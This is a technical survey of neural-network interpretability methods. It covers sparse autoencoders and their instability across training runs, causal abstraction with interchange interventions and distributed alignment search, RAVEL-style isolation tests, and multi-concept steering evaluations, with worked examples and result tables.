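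The dictionary has more entries than the layer has dimensions, often 16 or 32 times as many. The superposition hypothesis motivates this size. It holds that a network represents more properties than it has dimensions by giving each property a direction and using only a few at a time.

A layer with two activations might have a dictionary with three entries: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If an input produces activations (1.2, 1.6), the codes (1.2, 1.6, 0) and (0, 0, 2) both reconstruct them exactly. The values in the two codes add up to 2.8 and 2, so the second code, which has a single active feature, has the lower penalty.

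The encoder has to reach this code in one step. Suppose its weights equal the dictionary entries. The scores for the three features are then 1.2, 1.6 and 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2. The main SAE variants differ in how they turn scores into a code:

| Variant | Rule | Code in the example | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K, with K = 1 | Keep the K largest scores | (0, 0, 2) | (1.2, 1.6) |
| ReLU, with a constant of −1.6 | Add the constant, then set negative scores to zero | (0, 0, 0.4) | (0.24, 0.32) |
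| JumpReLU, with a threshold of 1.8 | Keep scores above a learned threshold unchanged | (0, 0, 2) | (1.2, 1.6) |

The ReLU version selects the right feature but activates it too weakly, although training can partly correct this by enlarging the encoder's weights. A later variant, BatchTopK, applies the limit on active features to a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more features than others. Matryoshka SAEs, another later variant, nest small dictionaries inside larger ones.

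To name a feature, researchers usually show a language model the texts that activate it most. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 such texts per feature and asked for a short description. A second copy of the model, given only the description, then had to predict which of 100 texts activated the feature. Half of them did. The feature's interpretability score is the share of correct predictions.

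### Features learned, named and confirmed

Dictionaries grew quickly in 2024. OpenAI trained one with 16 million entries on activations from GPT-4, and Anthropic trained one with 34 million on activations from Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic found features for famous people and places, and for more abstract concepts such as sarcasm and errors in code. Some features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images.

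Much of the later research uses smaller dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues used dictionaries with 73,728 entries for a layer of Gemma 2 and 131,072 for a layer of Llama 3. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used at most about 65,000 entries per dictionary for the language model Qwen3-1.7B. They reached millions by training separate dictionaries at three places in each of the model's 28 layers, for a total of about 5.5 million entries at the larger dictionary size. Some entries in neighbouring layers probably represent the same property.

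All of these figures count features that an SAE has learned. Far fewer features have a tested description, because Korznikov et al. scored only 200 from each SAE. A good score shows only that the description predicts when the feature is active. To confirm that the feature represents the concept described, a researcher needs independent evidence, such as a known generative factor, human labels or a controlled change. In one controlled change, He et al. made Qwen3 refuse requests by strengthening selected features, but they tested only one property.

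The number of features also depends on the size of the dictionary. In feature splitting, a concept that has one feature in a small dictionary has several in a larger one. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) applied their method to the image model CLIP. A dictionary with 3,072 entries had one feature for golden retrievers, while one with 12,288 had six related features for details such as fur, tails, muzzles and puppies. All six may be useful, but nothing in the activations makes either number correct. ReLU and Top-K SAEs kept almost the same broad retriever feature at both sizes, so splitting also depends on the method. The larger dictionary also had about 128 active features per input instead of 32, which may have contributed to the splitting.

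### Different runs, different features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs several times, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features were shared across runs. ReLU SAEs were more stable than Top-K ones. An SAE that recovered the concepts a network uses should learn the same features each time. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to break up activations, rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

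Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs could recover known vectors from artificial data. Each data point had 100 dimensions and was a sum of about 20 vectors from a list of 3,200. The SAEs had the right number of dictionary entries and active features. When every vector was equally common, a Top-K SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. A BatchTopK SAE closely matched only 3 of the 3,200, although its reconstructions explained about 67 per cent of the variance. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none.

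Real features differ greatly in how often they occur. When Korznikov and colleagues built this variation into the data, Top-K recovered 43 per cent of the vectors and the other three SAEs recovered between 7 and 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common. Each of the four explained about 71 per cent of the variance, so reconstruction quality did not reflect the difference in recovery.

Such results depend heavily on the data. Choi and colleagues tested a Top-K SAE on artificial data with 768 dimensions and about 60 active vectors. The SAE's dictionary entries had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the true vectors when there were 3,072 true vectors, but 0.18 when there were 12,288. Nobody knows which setting is closer to a real network.

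On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which one component could learn little or nothing. In one version, they froze the dictionary entries at their random starting values and trained only the encoder. In another, they trained the entries but kept each one's cosine similarity to its starting value at 0.8 or above. In a third, they froze the encoder's directions and trained the rest.

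The restricted version whose entries stayed near their starting values had an average interpretability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained BatchTopK SAE. When a classifier had to detect a property such as sentiment from the single best feature, frozen entries scored 0.70, the same as trained ones. Guessing would score 0.50. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a property by chance. The frozen entries did worse at editing facts inside the model and at reconstruction, where they explained 58 per cent of the variance for a JumpReLU SAE, compared with 85 per cent after full training.

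These are serious problems for the tests, but the second version is less random than it sounds. An entry with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting vector can still have a similarity of 0.6 to an unrelated direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional layer typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training could align entries with other directions far more closely than chance would. Frozen entries are a cleaner comparison, although their encoder still learns when to activate each one. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs.

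### Making the runs agree

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (May 2026) set out conditions under which different training runs should agree. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if two runs with unlimited data give almost the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and sign of the features. If runs persistently disagree, at least one has missed the network's own concepts, though agreement does not prove that the runs have found them.

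A stable dictionary isn't enough for this, because two SAEs with identical dictionaries could still differ on which features are present. With the three-entry dictionary above, the activations (1, 1) are the sum of the first two entries, but also 0.25 times the first plus 1.25 times the third. Both codes use two features and reconstruct the activations exactly.

Nelson and colleagues rule this out by requiring entries that occur together to be distinct enough. Take the features active for any two inputs, and let z be any code that uses only those features. The dictionary D must satisfy

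(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for a small δ, which means that the entries involved are close to perpendicular. Classical theory requires this for every possible combination of entries, and there are far too many to check. Nelson and colleagues require it only for combinations that occur in the data. Reconstruction must also be good, no two features may always occur together, and their strengths must vary enough.

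They made three changes to a Top-K SAE to meet these conditions. The first allows negative values, so one entry can represent both a direction and its opposite. The second penalises overlap between entries likely to be active together. The third replaces the one-step encoder with one that revises its code five times. The table shows the agreement between runs. Code agreement is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either, and dictionary agreement is the average cosine similarity of matched entries. Pythia is a small language model and DINOv2 is an image model.

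| Version | Artificial data, codes | Artificial data, dictionary | Pythia, codes | Pythia, dictionary | DINOv2, codes | DINOv2, dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Negative values allowed | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Overlap penalty added | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Five-step encoder added | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.81 |

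The full design was almost perfect on the artificial data but less stable than plain Top-K on both real models. It also reconstructed the real activations best, so Nelson and colleagues suspect that the instability comes from training. The artificial comparison disadvantaged Top-K because the true codes included negative values. A Top-K SAE needs two entries to represent a feature that can be positive or negative, and it had only as many entries as there were features. For language models, the best-supported change is the simplest one, allowing negative values.

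Choi and colleagues proposed a different remedy in October 2026. They suspected that one-step encoders produce poor codes, which then lead the dictionary astray during training. Their method, ConSDL, has no encoder. For each input, it searches for the non-negative code a that minimises

½‖x − W_dec a − b_dec‖² + λ‖a‖₁.

The penalty makes the selected features too weak. If x is exactly twice one entry of length 1 and λ is 0.4, the best strength under the penalty is 1.6 instead of 2. ConSDL therefore keeps the selected features and fits their strengths again without the penalty. It then updates the dictionary, with a further penalty on very similar entries that are active for the same input.

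ConSDL recovered the true dictionary and codes almost perfectly in 16 artificial settings, including large dictionaries and very uneven frequencies. On real activations from four small models, dictionary entries from different runs had an average similarity of 0.84, and the strengths of matched features had an average correlation of 0.78. Choi and colleagues report that these figures are 17.6 and 35.9 per cent above the average of six other methods. Compared with the best other method on each measure, the gain is small for the dictionary (1.9 per cent) but substantial for the codes (13.3 per cent).

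Agreement between runs can also be misleading. Without the penalty on similar entries, ConSDL's dictionaries for CLIP agreed better (0.85 instead of 0.78), but 5,564 of their 12,288 entries were duplicates, compared with about one when the penalty was used. In the artificial tests, methods whose runs agreed more also recovered the true dictionaries and codes better, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.99 respectively. This supports using agreement where the truth is unknown, but the test data were sparse sums of fixed vectors, as SAEs assume. ConSDL is also slower to train than an SAE, and Choi and colleagues did not test it on models with billions of parameters.

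Comparing models provides another check. In *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhu and Luo (2026) trained one SAE on activations from three image models. A learned gate assigns each feature mostly to a dictionary that all three models share or to private ones. The shared dictionary alone explained 54 per cent of the variance, and adding the private ones raised this to 60 per cent. The shared dictionary also explained about half of the variance for CLIP, which was not used in training. This suggests that the models have much in common, but the training objective rewards shared features, and the result does not test whether each entry is a separate concept.

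### Concepts that lie on a curve

An SAE represents a concept as a direction that can be more or less active. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel et al., 2026) shows that some concepts don't have this form. In a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for the days of the week form a closed loop, and those for colours lie on a curved surface. The shape affects what the model does. When Bhalla and colleagues moved activations gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" group to that of the "Thursday" group, the model's next-word probabilities changed smoothly.

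Suppose the activations for the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle. Two perpendicular vectors can reconstruct all seven if their coefficients may be negative, but neither vector represents a day. Seven vectors, one for each day, can also reconstruct them, with only one active at a time. With two vectors, a person has to look at both together to see the concept "day of the week". With seven, each vector has an obvious name, but none of them shows that Sunday is next to Monday.

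Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on Llama and found a mixture of the two solutions. The SAEs needed many more features to reconstruct a curve than the curve has dimensions, and the features overlapped. When the curve represented years, most of the SAEs learned some features for the last digit, which were active for every tenth year, and others for the decade. A label such as "years ending in 7" may describe one of these features perfectly without identifying the concept it belongs to.

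Bhalla and colleagues looked for such groups by measuring which features tend to be active together or to exclude each other, after allowing for how common each feature is. This method grouped features correctly in a small test with three features each for colours, days and temperature, whereas comparing the directions of their dictionary entries did not. It also found a group that nobody had been looking for, related to measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts.

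Curves may also explain some of the disagreement between runs, because many different sets of entries can cover the same loop equally well. They can't explain all of it, because most of the SAEs also failed on the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, which contained only straight directions.

### General and specific features

People also organise concepts in levels. A tennis racket is a more specific concept than tennis, so a "tennis" feature should be active whenever a "tennis racket" feature is. Training for sparsity discourages this, because using one feature instead of two lowers the sparsity penalty or leaves room for another feature. In feature absorption, the specific feature also represents the general concept, and the general feature is inactive on some inputs where it should be active.

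Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues tested this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026), using six kinds of SAE on three image encoders. For most kinds, they linked a parent feature to a child feature if the parent was usually active when the child was. Most of the resulting hierarchies had only two levels. The exception was a Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity limits. On CLIP, about 1,150 of its 3,341 connected features were at the third level or below.

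Some of the hierarchies make sense. One has birds at the top, then chickens, then roosters, hens and eggs, although it also lists angels as birds. Another groups swimming pools with billiards tables, apparently because CLIP was trained on captions in which both are a kind of "pool". Building a hierarchy into the SAE did not guarantee a sensible one. In the version with a fixed hierarchy, the supposedly specific features were often more general than their parents.

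Grandien and colleagues also describe a softer form of absorption, in which both features are active but the general one weakens as the specific one strengthens. Matryoshka SAEs reduced complete absorption but still had this problem. An inactive "tennis" feature is therefore poor evidence that a picture has nothing to do with tennis, and a weakly active one is poor evidence that tennis plays only a small part in it.

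### Checking features against human labels

The most direct test is whether features match concepts that people have already labelled. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) used bird photographs with 312 labelled attributes, such as breast pattern, and everyday scenes with labelled objects. For each label, the study looked for the best single feature and the best group of up to three, counting the concept as present if any feature in the group was active.

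Groups matched the labels better than single features for every kind of SAE. One concept often corresponds to several features, each covering some of the cases. The rule can't handle a concept that requires two features at once. In an example from Klotz and colleagues, "striped belly" splits into a feature for stripes and one for bellies. A group of these two would also count a plain belly as striped.

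A match may come from something else in the picture, as with the brown cats. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image editor to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, for example by changing a bird's breast from solid to spotted. The "spotted" group should switch on and the "solid" group off. If the first group's activity rises by 0.4 on average and the second's falls by 0.3, the score is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. Untrained SAEs and random activations scored close to zero. On the bird photographs, two existing measures of whether features have a single meaning hardly distinguished trained from untrained SAEs. Klotz and colleagues did not try the half-frozen SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues, which would be a harder test.

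Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded less well to the edits. For Top-K SAEs on the bird pictures, the match improved up to 2,048 entries, while the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. JumpReLU SAEs showed no such fall. On the everyday scenes, most variants responded best at about 512 to 1,024 entries. A larger dictionary offers more features to choose from, and some of the extra matches seem to rely on properties that merely accompany the labelled one.

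A linear probe trained on the labels matched them much better than any of the SAEs did, so the activations contained some labelled information that was not in any small group of features. The edited bird pictures cover 45 attributes, and the largest dictionary had 4,096 entries, while the largest dictionary of 2024 had several thousand times as many.

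## Locating the variables of a causal hypothesis in a network

In causal abstraction, the researcher first writes a small causal model of how a network might solve a task, with a name and a rule for each variable, and then looks for those variables in the network's activations. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, learns its features before anyone names them. Each variable in the causal model is a concept, and the network contains it if replacing some part of the activations changes the network's output in the way the causal model predicts. CaCE also relies on interventions, but it changes the input instead of the computation inside the network.

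### Copying a value from one run to another

Suppose a network adds three numbers, i, j and k. The hypothesis is that it first computes S = i + j and then outputs S + k. An interchange intervention tests whether a particular group of activations holds S:

1. Run the network on a base input, such as (2, 3, 4). The output is 9.
2. Run it on a source input, such as (1, 6, 5), and save the activations in the candidate group.
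3. Run the base input again, but overwrite the candidate group with the saved activations.
4. Compare the output with the causal model's prediction. Replacing S = 5 with S = 7 and leaving k at 4 gives 11.

An output of 11 supports the hypothesis. An output of 9 means changing these activations has no effect, as in the earlier hand-built network whose first hidden value equals i + j but never reaches the output. An output of 12, the answer for the source input, would suggest the group also holds k.

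Researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs, because a single pair is weak evidence. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these base–source pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the causal model's.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how the test can fail even when the hypothesis is right. Their example is a network that computes "and" for two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its hidden values are

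h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂,  h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and it outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. This gives the right answer for all four inputs. The causal model has one variable for each input and outputs "true" if both equal 1.

Suppose we guess that h₁ holds the first variable. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), the causal model predicts "true", because the swap changes the first variable to 1 and the second is already 1. In the network, the swap raises h₁ from −0.34 to 0.60 and leaves h₂ at 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, so the network outputs "false".

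This is the only one of the 16 possible pairs that fails, so the IIA is 94 per cent even though the guess is wrong. A swap that did nothing would score 75 per cent, because the causal model predicts a changed output for only four of the pairs. An IIA figure therefore means little unless it is compared with such a baseline.

The failed swap also leaves the hidden layer at (0.60, 0.94), a combination that none of the four inputs produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) is about this side effect of interventions. It matters because a network's response to activations it never normally has may be weak evidence of how it normally works.

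### Learning a rotation

In the "and" network, the first variable lies along the direction (0.94, 0.34), which involves both hidden values. If we copy only the part of the activations along that direction, the hidden layer becomes (0.60, 1.28). These values sum to 1.88 and the output is "true", as predicted. Copying along this direction gives the predicted output for all 16 pairs.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns such directions. It rotates the activations, copies some of the rotated coordinates from the source run, and rotates back. If the columns of Q are the perpendicular unit vectors that span the copied subspace, the new activations are

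h_new = h_base + QQᵀ(h_source − h_base).

Gradient descent adjusts Q until the network's output after the swap matches the causal model's prediction as often as possible. The network's weights stay fixed. The researcher still chooses the layer and the number of dimensions. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a later version, Boundless DAS, that learns the number of dimensions as well, and applied it to the language model Alpaca.

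Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a small network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs match or neither does. The obvious causal model has one variable for each pair, recording whether its objects match. In the first layer, DAS found subspaces for both variables with an IIA of 1.00, while the best search over groups of individual neurons reached 0.60. Another causal model, whose only variable was the identity of the first object, scored 0.52, about chance. Each score is the best of three runs, measured on the training data.

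They then applied DAS to a version of the language model BERT that decides whether one sentence implies another. The two sentences differ in one word. For example, "a man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi". Negation reverses the relation. The causal model has one variable for whether the differing word in the first sentence implies the one in the second, and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 using 256 of the 768 dimensions in the ninth layer for each variable, while the closest match among individual neurons scored 0.51.

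Geiger and colleagues also tried to split the subspace for the relation between the words into one part for each word, and succeeded with an IIA of 0.98. BERT had apparently stored the two words in that subspace, and copying both words also copies their relation. A perfect IIA therefore doesn't establish that the layer has already computed the concept. In the smaller network, the same test gave an IIA of only 0.51, so the layer there does seem to represent "these two match" separately from the objects themselves.

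### Changing a city's country and nothing else

DAS as described so far only has to produce the predicted change, so a subspace that carried everything about a city would also succeed at changing its country. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset to detect this. The dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with four to six attributes for each type. The attributes for cities are country, language, latitude, longitude, time zone and continent.

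Suppose a method proposes a subspace for "continent". The researcher runs the language model on a prompt about Paris, but replaces the values in that subspace with those from a prompt about Tokyo. If the prompt asks for the continent, the answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". If it asks what language people in Paris speak, the answer should remain "French". The cause score is the share of answers that change as intended, and the isolation score is the share of other answers that stay the same. The final score is the average of the two.

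The table gives final scores, in per cent, for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues tested each method on entities it had not seen and, separately, on new wordings of the prompts.

| What the swap copies | Training signal | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole activation vector | None | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | None | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE features | None | 48.6 | 46.8 |
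| Subspace from a linear probe | Attribute labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Subspace from DAS | Intended answers | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Subspace from DAS, also trained for isolation | Intended answers | 60.1 | 65.6 |

For principal components and SAE features, a classifier trained on attribute labels chose which coordinates to copy.

An edit that changed nothing would score 0 for cause and, on prompts the model answers correctly, 100 for isolation, for an average of 50. The SAE therefore did no better on the combined score than leaving the model alone, and even the best method succeeded only modestly. The SAE did poorly partly because of its reconstruction error, which alters the activations before anyone edits a feature. It was also small by later standards, with 16,384 features.

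SAEs have also done poorly on this kind of test in later work with other models. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that includes arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, again found that DAS located causal variables best and that SAE features were no better than individual neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) used SAEs with about 65,000 features on Gemma 2. An automatic search for the smallest set of features that would change a city's country selected 2,828 features from a Top-K SAE and 12,900 from a ReLU one. The search may have kept some unnecessary features, but these SAEs clearly don't represent "country" with a single feature. When Hoang and colleagues removed the same feature in many contexts, the effects on the model's output seldom pointed in a consistent direction.

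Some failures may be due to the language model rather than the methods. Country and language were hard to separate, as were latitude and longitude, and all five supervised methods in Huang and colleagues' comparison had trouble with the same pairs. Language and continent could be separated. Isolation also improved with depth, rising from about 0.5 in layer 8 to 0.8 in layer 16 for the "country" subspace.

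### A map flexible enough to fit anything

Rotations can only find variables that occupy flat subspaces. A more flexible invertible map could also find concepts that lie on curves, but if any invertible map is allowed, the test becomes uninformative. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that every causal model that solves a task then fits every network that solves it, with perfect IIA. The main conditions are that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer can still lead to every output, and that the network is large enough to hold the causal model's variables.

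*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a circuit that decides whether two pairs of inputs are either both matched or both unmatched. The circuit computes d₁, whether the first pair matches, and d₂, the final answer, which it works out directly from all four inputs and then outputs. Nothing in the circuit separately represents whether the second pair matches. But the second pair matches exactly when d₁ and d₂ are equal, so a map that records whether they are equal supplies the missing variable, and interventions on that variable have all the predicted effects. Under this map, changing the variable for the first pair while keeping the second fixed requires changing both d₁ and d₂.

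Sutter and colleagues found that these maps are learnable in practice. In the matching task, rotations gave a lower IIA in later layers, which seemed to show where the network did its comparisons. The drop disappeared with nonlinear maps. They also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the causal model's variable was the order of the names. Nonlinear maps reached an IIA of 100 per cent even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes a network that solves the task. Rotations came close to a perfect IIA only in the fully trained model.

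One response is to allow only rotations. Sutter and colleagues accept this where there is reason to think the network stores the variable linearly, but the test assumes linearity and so can't provide evidence for it. Rotations can also give misleading results. In their 2023 paper, Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks with 16 input values. DAS could not raise the IIA of small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. An untrained network of the same size is therefore a useful control for any map.

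In their reply to the theorem, Geiger and colleagues concede that in a minimal sense every network implements every algorithm, but argue that an explanation should also predict what the network will do with inputs that weren't used to find the variables. For example, a language model that checks whether a price lies between two numbers should use the same variables when the price is in Turkish lira. They cite evidence that variables found with linear maps help predict a model's answers to such variations. They know of no case where a causal variable has been found stored nonlinearly in a pretrained language model, though some features need several dimensions.

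Generalisation is the better safeguard because a researcher can test it. When Sutter and colleagues trained their nonlinear maps on one set of names and tested them on another, the IIA was low. The same maps had worked on new sentences that reused the old names, so an ordinary held-out sample isn't enough, and the new inputs have to differ in a way that would expose a memorised answer. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that nonlinear maps brought large gains in locating variables in a competition that used the MIB benchmark. Memorisation could explain such gains, but this is less likely for the two-names task, because the competition's hidden test for that task uses new names and objects.

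Even if a causal model fits a network well, another might fit equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this approach "what-then-where", because the algorithm is specified before the search, and shows that several algorithms can align with the same network. In *Position*, Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Similarly, two causal models may be indistinguishable until someone tries an intervention for which they predict different results.

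### When a block of coordinates keeps its meaning

A milder ambiguity remains even if the subspace is right. Suppose "position" occupies a block of two learned coordinates. One training run may store horizontal and vertical position in them, while another stores the two diagonals. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, work out which changes of coordinates are harmless. They assume a causal model in which each concept depends on its own block, and consider only interventions that set whole blocks. A change of coordinates then preserves every such model if and only if it applies an invertible function to each block separately and afterwards at most reorders the coordinates. If the coordinates are reordered, the researcher has to keep track of which ones belong to which concept.

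A change of coordinates can make a concept harder to read and edit even when no information is lost. Suppose two binary coordinates, x₁ and x₂, each hold one concept, and we replace x₁ with y₁, which is 1 when x₁ and x₂ differ and 0 when they match, and keep y₂ = x₂. Reading the first concept now takes both coordinates. Setting it to 0 means copying y₂ into y₁, so the right edit depends on the input.

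The practical advice is to edit a whole block instead of its individual coordinates. This suits SAEs, which often spread one concept over several features. In a small synthetic experiment, Zaghw and colleagues translated edits from one autoencoder to another trained independently, and the edits kept roughly their intended effects.

The theorem permits nonlinear functions within a block, so nonlinearity alone doesn't destroy a concept's causal meaning, but mixing blocks can. The theorem doesn't resolve the problem Sutter and colleagues raised, because it assumes a valid causal model and its blocks, and a sufficiently flexible map can fabricate both.

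### The cost of each variable

DAS can only locate variables that someone has proposed. For each variable, a researcher has to specify its place in a causal model and provide pairs of inputs, along with the answer the network should give after every swap. A computer can generate the answers when the causal model is a short program, but somebody has to collect facts about cities first. In the competition, the multiple-choice task had 110 training examples, while a version of RAVEL with only three attributes had 100,000.

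The theory sets no fixed limit on the number of variables, but the experiments have been small. Geiger and colleagues aligned at most two at a time. The full RAVEL dataset has 23 attributes, with at most six for any one kind of entity, and the best method trains a subspace for each attribute. If the subspaces have to be perpendicular, the number of dimensions in the layer also limits how many variables can fit. BERT's 768-dimensional layer has space for three variables at 256 dimensions each, or twelve at 64 dimensions each. With 64-dimensional subspaces, the IIA for the two variables was still 0.96.

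Automated methods have so far made the search easier, but they still require a hypothesis. With Boundless DAS, researchers don't have to try different subspace sizes by hand. *HyperDAS* (2025) goes further by training a hypernetwork, a network that generates settings for another network, to help identify the features that carry a concept. The hypernetwork still learns from counterfactual examples, so someone has to propose a variable, such as "country", and supply the answers that changing it should produce.

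## Testing whether several concepts can be changed separately

RAVEL tests whether editing a city's country in a model leaves the city's language unchanged, and the best method on that benchmark learns a subspace for this purpose. SAE features are not trained to do this. Researchers often pick a feature because it is active when a concept is present, then assume that strengthening it will change that concept and little else. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by measuring how well features track several known concepts, then changing one feature at a time and measuring the effect on all the concepts.

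### Sentences with four known concepts

The researchers used a grammar, a set of rules for building sentences at random, to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. Each sentence has a voice (active or passive), a tense (present or past), a sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and a domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present-tense, positive and about science. These values are chosen before the words, so the labels are known exactly.

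In the basic version of the data, the four concepts are independent. In other versions, positive sentiment and science occur together more often, with correlations of up to 1. Mueller and colleagues trained SAEs on each version but always tested them on sentences with independent concepts, so an SAE that had merged "positive" with "science" would score worse.

The activations came from two language models, Pythia-70M (70 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion). The comparison included ReLU and Top-K SAEs, sparse shift autoencoders (which learn from the differences between pairs of texts), and SpADE, an SAE that makes weaker assumptions about how concepts are arranged. It also included individual neurons, an untrained SAE, public SAEs trained on ordinary text, and linear probes trained on the concept labels.

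### Scoring the match between features and concepts

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is a standard measure of how well a method recovers known factors. For each concept z_j, one finds the feature f_j that correlates with it most strongly in the training data, then averages the correlations on the test data:

MCC = (1/n) Σ_j corr(f_j, z_j).

It equals 1 if every concept has a feature that matches it perfectly, apart from order and scale. Sentiment and domain each have more than two values, so Mueller and colleagues treated each value, such as "positive", as a separate yes-or-no concept and first averaged within sentiment or domain.

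A low MCC doesn't show what went wrong. For that, they used four scores from a framework called DCI-ES. Two of these start from a table of how much each feature contributes to predicting each concept, with every concept's column adding up to 1. Here is an invented example with four features and two concepts:

| Feature | Tense | Sentiment | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
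| 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Completeness | 0.64 | 0.24 | |

A feature's disentanglement score is 1 minus the entropy of its row, where the row is rescaled to add up to 1 and the entropy to have a maximum of 1. Feature 2 is equally useful for both concepts, so it scores 0. Completeness is the same calculation for a concept's column. Tense depends mainly on one feature and scores 0.64, while sentiment depends on three and scores 0.24.

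The other two scores use all the features together. Informativeness measures how accurately a classifier can predict the concepts from them. Explicitness is high if a very simple classifier can predict the concepts accurately.

Probes had the highest MCC up to a correlation of 0.9 between the two concepts, usually by a wide margin. Top-K SAEs and sparse shift autoencoders did best among the methods that don't use labels. Mueller and colleagues report that sparse shift autoencoders kept their score even at a correlation of 1, and say that the theory predicts this. That is puzzling, because the theory requires pairs in which one concept changes without the other, and at a correlation of 1 "positive" and "science" always change together.

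All the SAEs scored high on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness but low on completeness. Most features tracked one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. A probe generally needed about ten features to approach its best score, though with ReLU SAEs it was still improving at 50 features.

Based on these scores, Mueller and colleagues expected that steering a single feature might not be enough to change its concept, but would leave the other concepts unchanged.

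### Steering one concept and measuring the rest

For each concept value, they took the feature that correlated with it most strongly and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. They added back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so that any change came from the feature. They then used a probe on the model's last layer to measure the change in the log-odds of every concept value. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability, so an increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

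Selectivity is a feature's absolute effect on its own concept value, divided by the sum of its absolute effects on the values of the other three concepts. If the "past" feature changes the log-odds of "past" by 2, and its absolute effects on voice, sentiment and domain add up to 4, its selectivity is 0.5. Independence divides the same numerator by the sum of the absolute effects that the other concepts' features have on "past". The table shows the averages.

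| SAE | Correlation in training data | Pythia, independence | Pythia, selectivity | Gemma, independence | Gemma, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

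Contrary to the expectation, steering changed many other concepts along with the intended one. A selectivity of 1 means that the intended effect is as large as all the unintended ones combined, and every average was below 1. The best single feature scored 1.29, so its unintended effects added up to 78 per cent of the intended one. Mueller and colleagues take such maximum scores as a sign that the SAEs recover at least one concept selectively, which seems generous.

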